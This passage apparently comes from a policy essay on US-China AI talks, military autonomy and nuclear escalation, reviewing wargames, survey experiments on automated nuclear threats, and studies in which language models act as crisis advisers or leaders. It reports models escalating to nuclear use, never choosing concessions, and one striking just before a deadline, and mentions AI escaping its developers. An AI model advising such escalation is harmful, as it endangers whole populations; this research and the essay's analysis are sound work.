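The next agreements came from trade negotiators. Qin (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States. This was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but officials from both governments had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Phoenix Television's *US Treasury secretary: China and the US will continue discussing AI in Shenzhen* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

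Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the Trump administration's name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text puts the exchange "in November 2026" and uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

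It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks. But neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

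AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described an agreement on military AI in several ways in an interview on 20 November. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

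These three commitments are very different. Taken literally, the first would forbid warships' automatic missile defences. The other two would permit nearly everything that worries Scharre, because a flash war would start with minor actions such as jamming, a warning shot or a cyberattack. An admiral could also personally launch a major operation and then leave the boats to fight it by themselves.

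The Chinese account doesn't include a military pledge. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, which could refer to civilian AI as easily as to military AI. The pledge so far rests on the description of one American official, Bessent, though Xi's words don't contradict his, and leaders sometimes agree on more than their press offices publish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

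### What remains uncovered, and some proposals

The incident channel could matter more than the pledge, but the sentence that creates it does not define an incident. The dialogue began in trade talks, and its American spokesman has been the treasury secretary, so officials on both sides may have in mind an AI system that escapes its developers or attacks a bank. The two governments would probably handle a clash between drones through military channels, which Beijing has closed before, and a hotline does not help if one side stays silent to apply pressure.

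No joint commitment deals specifically with AI in warning systems, or with autonomy in conventional weapons below the level of Bessent's "major" actions. The existing commitments also have no means of verification. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a boat that waits for an officer's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the setting after the inspectors leave. Each government has its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, so verification matters less there. It matters a great deal for boats and drones, because a navy that suspected its rival of cheating would expect to lose the first exchange of fire.

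Several proposals avoid this difficulty because they require no changes to the software. Bresnick thinks binding limits may not be achievable in the short term and recommends talks between officials, between the two militaries and among outside experts. These would let each side learn what the other fears and begin to work out norms for using AI in a crisis. He suggests that American officials cite the Chinese scholars' warnings to make their case.

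Horowitz and Scharre offered a more detailed list of confidence-building measures in their 2021 report for CNAS. One is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement required ships to signal their manoeuvres and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that others know they are autonomous, keeping such vehicles out of certain areas, sharing testing standards, and agreeing on strict human control of nuclear launch decisions.

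An incidents agreement looks like the most promising option for the western Pacific. It would regulate behaviour that the other navy can observe, such as how close a boat comes or whether it aims a weapon, so neither side would have to reveal its code. Programmers could write many of the rules into the boats' software, which might follow them more reliably than an ambitious captain would. The non-binding rules for naval and air encounters that the two countries agreed in 2014 and 2015 are a starting point. Such rules work best before anyone has fired. After the first shot, each government would still need to reach the other quickly and get an answer.

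## What wargames, surveys and model simulations found

Nobody knows what two governments would do after a first shot between autonomous forces. One way to study this is with wargames, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. Wargames are good evidence of how experienced people think about AI weapons, but much weaker evidence of how the weapons would behave, because the game's designers largely decide that.

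### Games with human players

The wargame in RAND's 2020 report came closest to testing for a flash war. In it, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. For example, a navy might switch its patrol boats to automatic to show resolve, which would make an unwanted clash more likely when tension is highest. The RAND researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. They also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack that kills people is more likely to draw a response.

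RAND called this work exploratory. One game can show how speed might lead to escalation, but not how often it would.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game at Stanford University, with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The teams advised the American president in an imagined 2026 crisis, in which a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. Teams received different briefings on how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. Every team then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed members of the Chinese militia. Some teams were told that China was trying to escalate, and others that it was trying to keep things as they were.

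China's posture affected what the teams recommended. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically clear effect, though accuracy showed a hint of one. With only about five teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the game could easily have missed a moderate effect. If training really made no difference to the recommendations, that is concerning. People who write the rules for an automatic weapon ought to care whether its crew understands it, since poor training contributed to the deaths caused by Patriot missiles in 2003.

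Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, took part in a related game at Stanford's Hoover Institution and describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In his room, American political staffers and China specialists played China's military leaders. They could switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of a whole fleet and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group that played kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway.

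The players' caution fits Horowitz's view that militaries want to keep control. But the players were in a conference room with time to talk. None of them was losing ships while waiting for an officer to approve a shot, which is when a navy would most want to drop the rule.

The most reassuring result comes from two games that CSIS ran in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a rival nuclear power, which CSIS had scripted to escalate in every round. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown. The two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy, economic pressure and military steps.

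The games could not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS takes their results as evidence that it is not. The games compared a rival whose AI was known with one whose AI was unknown, and no group faced a rival without AI. They also included no machine that acted faster than the players could. Players in both groups worried that the rival's AI might misread the extra surveillance they wanted to carry out. CSIS adds that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun, which is the stage that matters for flash war.

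### Perimeter and automated threats

CSIS also warned that attacking a rival's networks could blind the rival and trigger a "dead hand". This is the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. The system was only partly automatic, because an officer in a protected bunker still had a role.

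Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether an aggressor could use a fully automatic system to make threats, rather than to answer an attack as Perimeter was designed to do. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy both countries. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer could work the same way, because a computer doesn't weigh the consequences of nuclear war unless somebody has programmed it to.

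To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows the difference automation made.

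| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Fear of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

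In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later two surveys, which made those surveys harder tests.

The public found automated threats more credible, but the MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated. They were still slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

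Governments therefore have a reason to automate nuclear launch, though a fairly weak one. Horowitz's thesis about second-strike capability does not cover it, because even a government that is sure it could retaliate might want a more frightening threat. However, the respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, just as it would struggle to show that its patrol boats wait for an officer's approval.

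### Language models as advisers

Other researchers have given the leaders' roles to large language models. These studies test the models' judgement as possible advisers, not combat at machine speed. A model reads a description of a crisis and picks an option, and the time it takes doesn't affect the result. Developers have since released newer models than the ones tested. The studies are mostly relevant to a slower danger, that officials will act on bad advice from AI, as American officers nearly did in the spring of 2026 with the false report about a Chinese ship.

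In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the first results to attract wide attention. They tested five models in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, occasionally as far as nuclear use.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the Stanford game, in 80 simulated games for each study. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. The models were more willing to escalate in the first half of the game, and GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon fire on its own. The models also wrote out discussions between imaginary team members, who hardly ever disagreed. Describing the team members in the instructions as pacifists or as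 aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models were therefore much better at imitating the experts' usual choices than at reproducing the arguments between them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported the most alarming numbers. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, the model leading each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

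In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for use against military forces. The only exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

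GPT-5.2 escalated far more when it faced a deadline. In games without one it was usually restrained, and it lost every such game against the other two models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the deadline. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Even so, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may give very different advice to a government that thinks it is running out of time.

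Payne also built accidental escalation into the rules. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. Once, it had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne made up the accident rate, so these games don't show how often real accidents would happen, but they do show that a side can't rely on a carefully limited nuclear strike staying limited.

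Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. They gave 151 short scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in those a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

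Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% to 23% of the models' answers on escalation, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and actual use made up under 2% of each model's answers. The combined share also varied by country, averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. In a smaller check where models could propose their own answers, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

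The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers could ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so the study doesn't show whether people would have threatened less or agreed more.

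### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline in Payne's. The difference must come mostly from how the researchers set up the tests.

The two figures differ partly because they are shares of different things. Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike by either side, while the figure of under 2% is a share of single answers. If each decision has an independent probability p of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, so n is roughly 31. A probability of 2% per decision would then produce nuclear use in about 47% of games, and it would take a probability of about 9% to reach 95%.

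The rest probably comes from the rules. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no opponent and kept no score. In Payne's games, territory went to whichever side had escalated further on that turn, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that held back while its opponent escalated automatically lost ground. Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, but some of what he measured may be models trying to win a game that rewarded escalation.

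*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. League and Dawson, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states run by AI players. When the players set their own goals and could make any move, they found ways to avoid war, even when one side had additional tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

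These were only a few runs, and League and Dawson admit that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves caused the difference from Payne's results. They also mention a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text because it contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. A few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately, could help settle the question.

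The language of the prompt can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a country that was already winning, recommended one in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so neither study shows what advice a Chinese officer would get by asking in Chinese.

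### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether simple changes to the set-up could reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. In one test, they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before each move. This cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Changing one setting to make the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%. Giving the model a short summary of expert advice on escalation cut it by only 8%.

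Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model and ten runs of each version are limited evidence for that conclusion. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. They did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

Instructions can also push a model toward escalation, as the explicit goal did in League and Dawson's game. Lamparth and colleagues found the same effect with priorities that sound sensible. They told the models that the president wanted first to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the carrier group, and then to avoid escalating the crisis. With these priorities added, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 became less likely to recommend holding fire.
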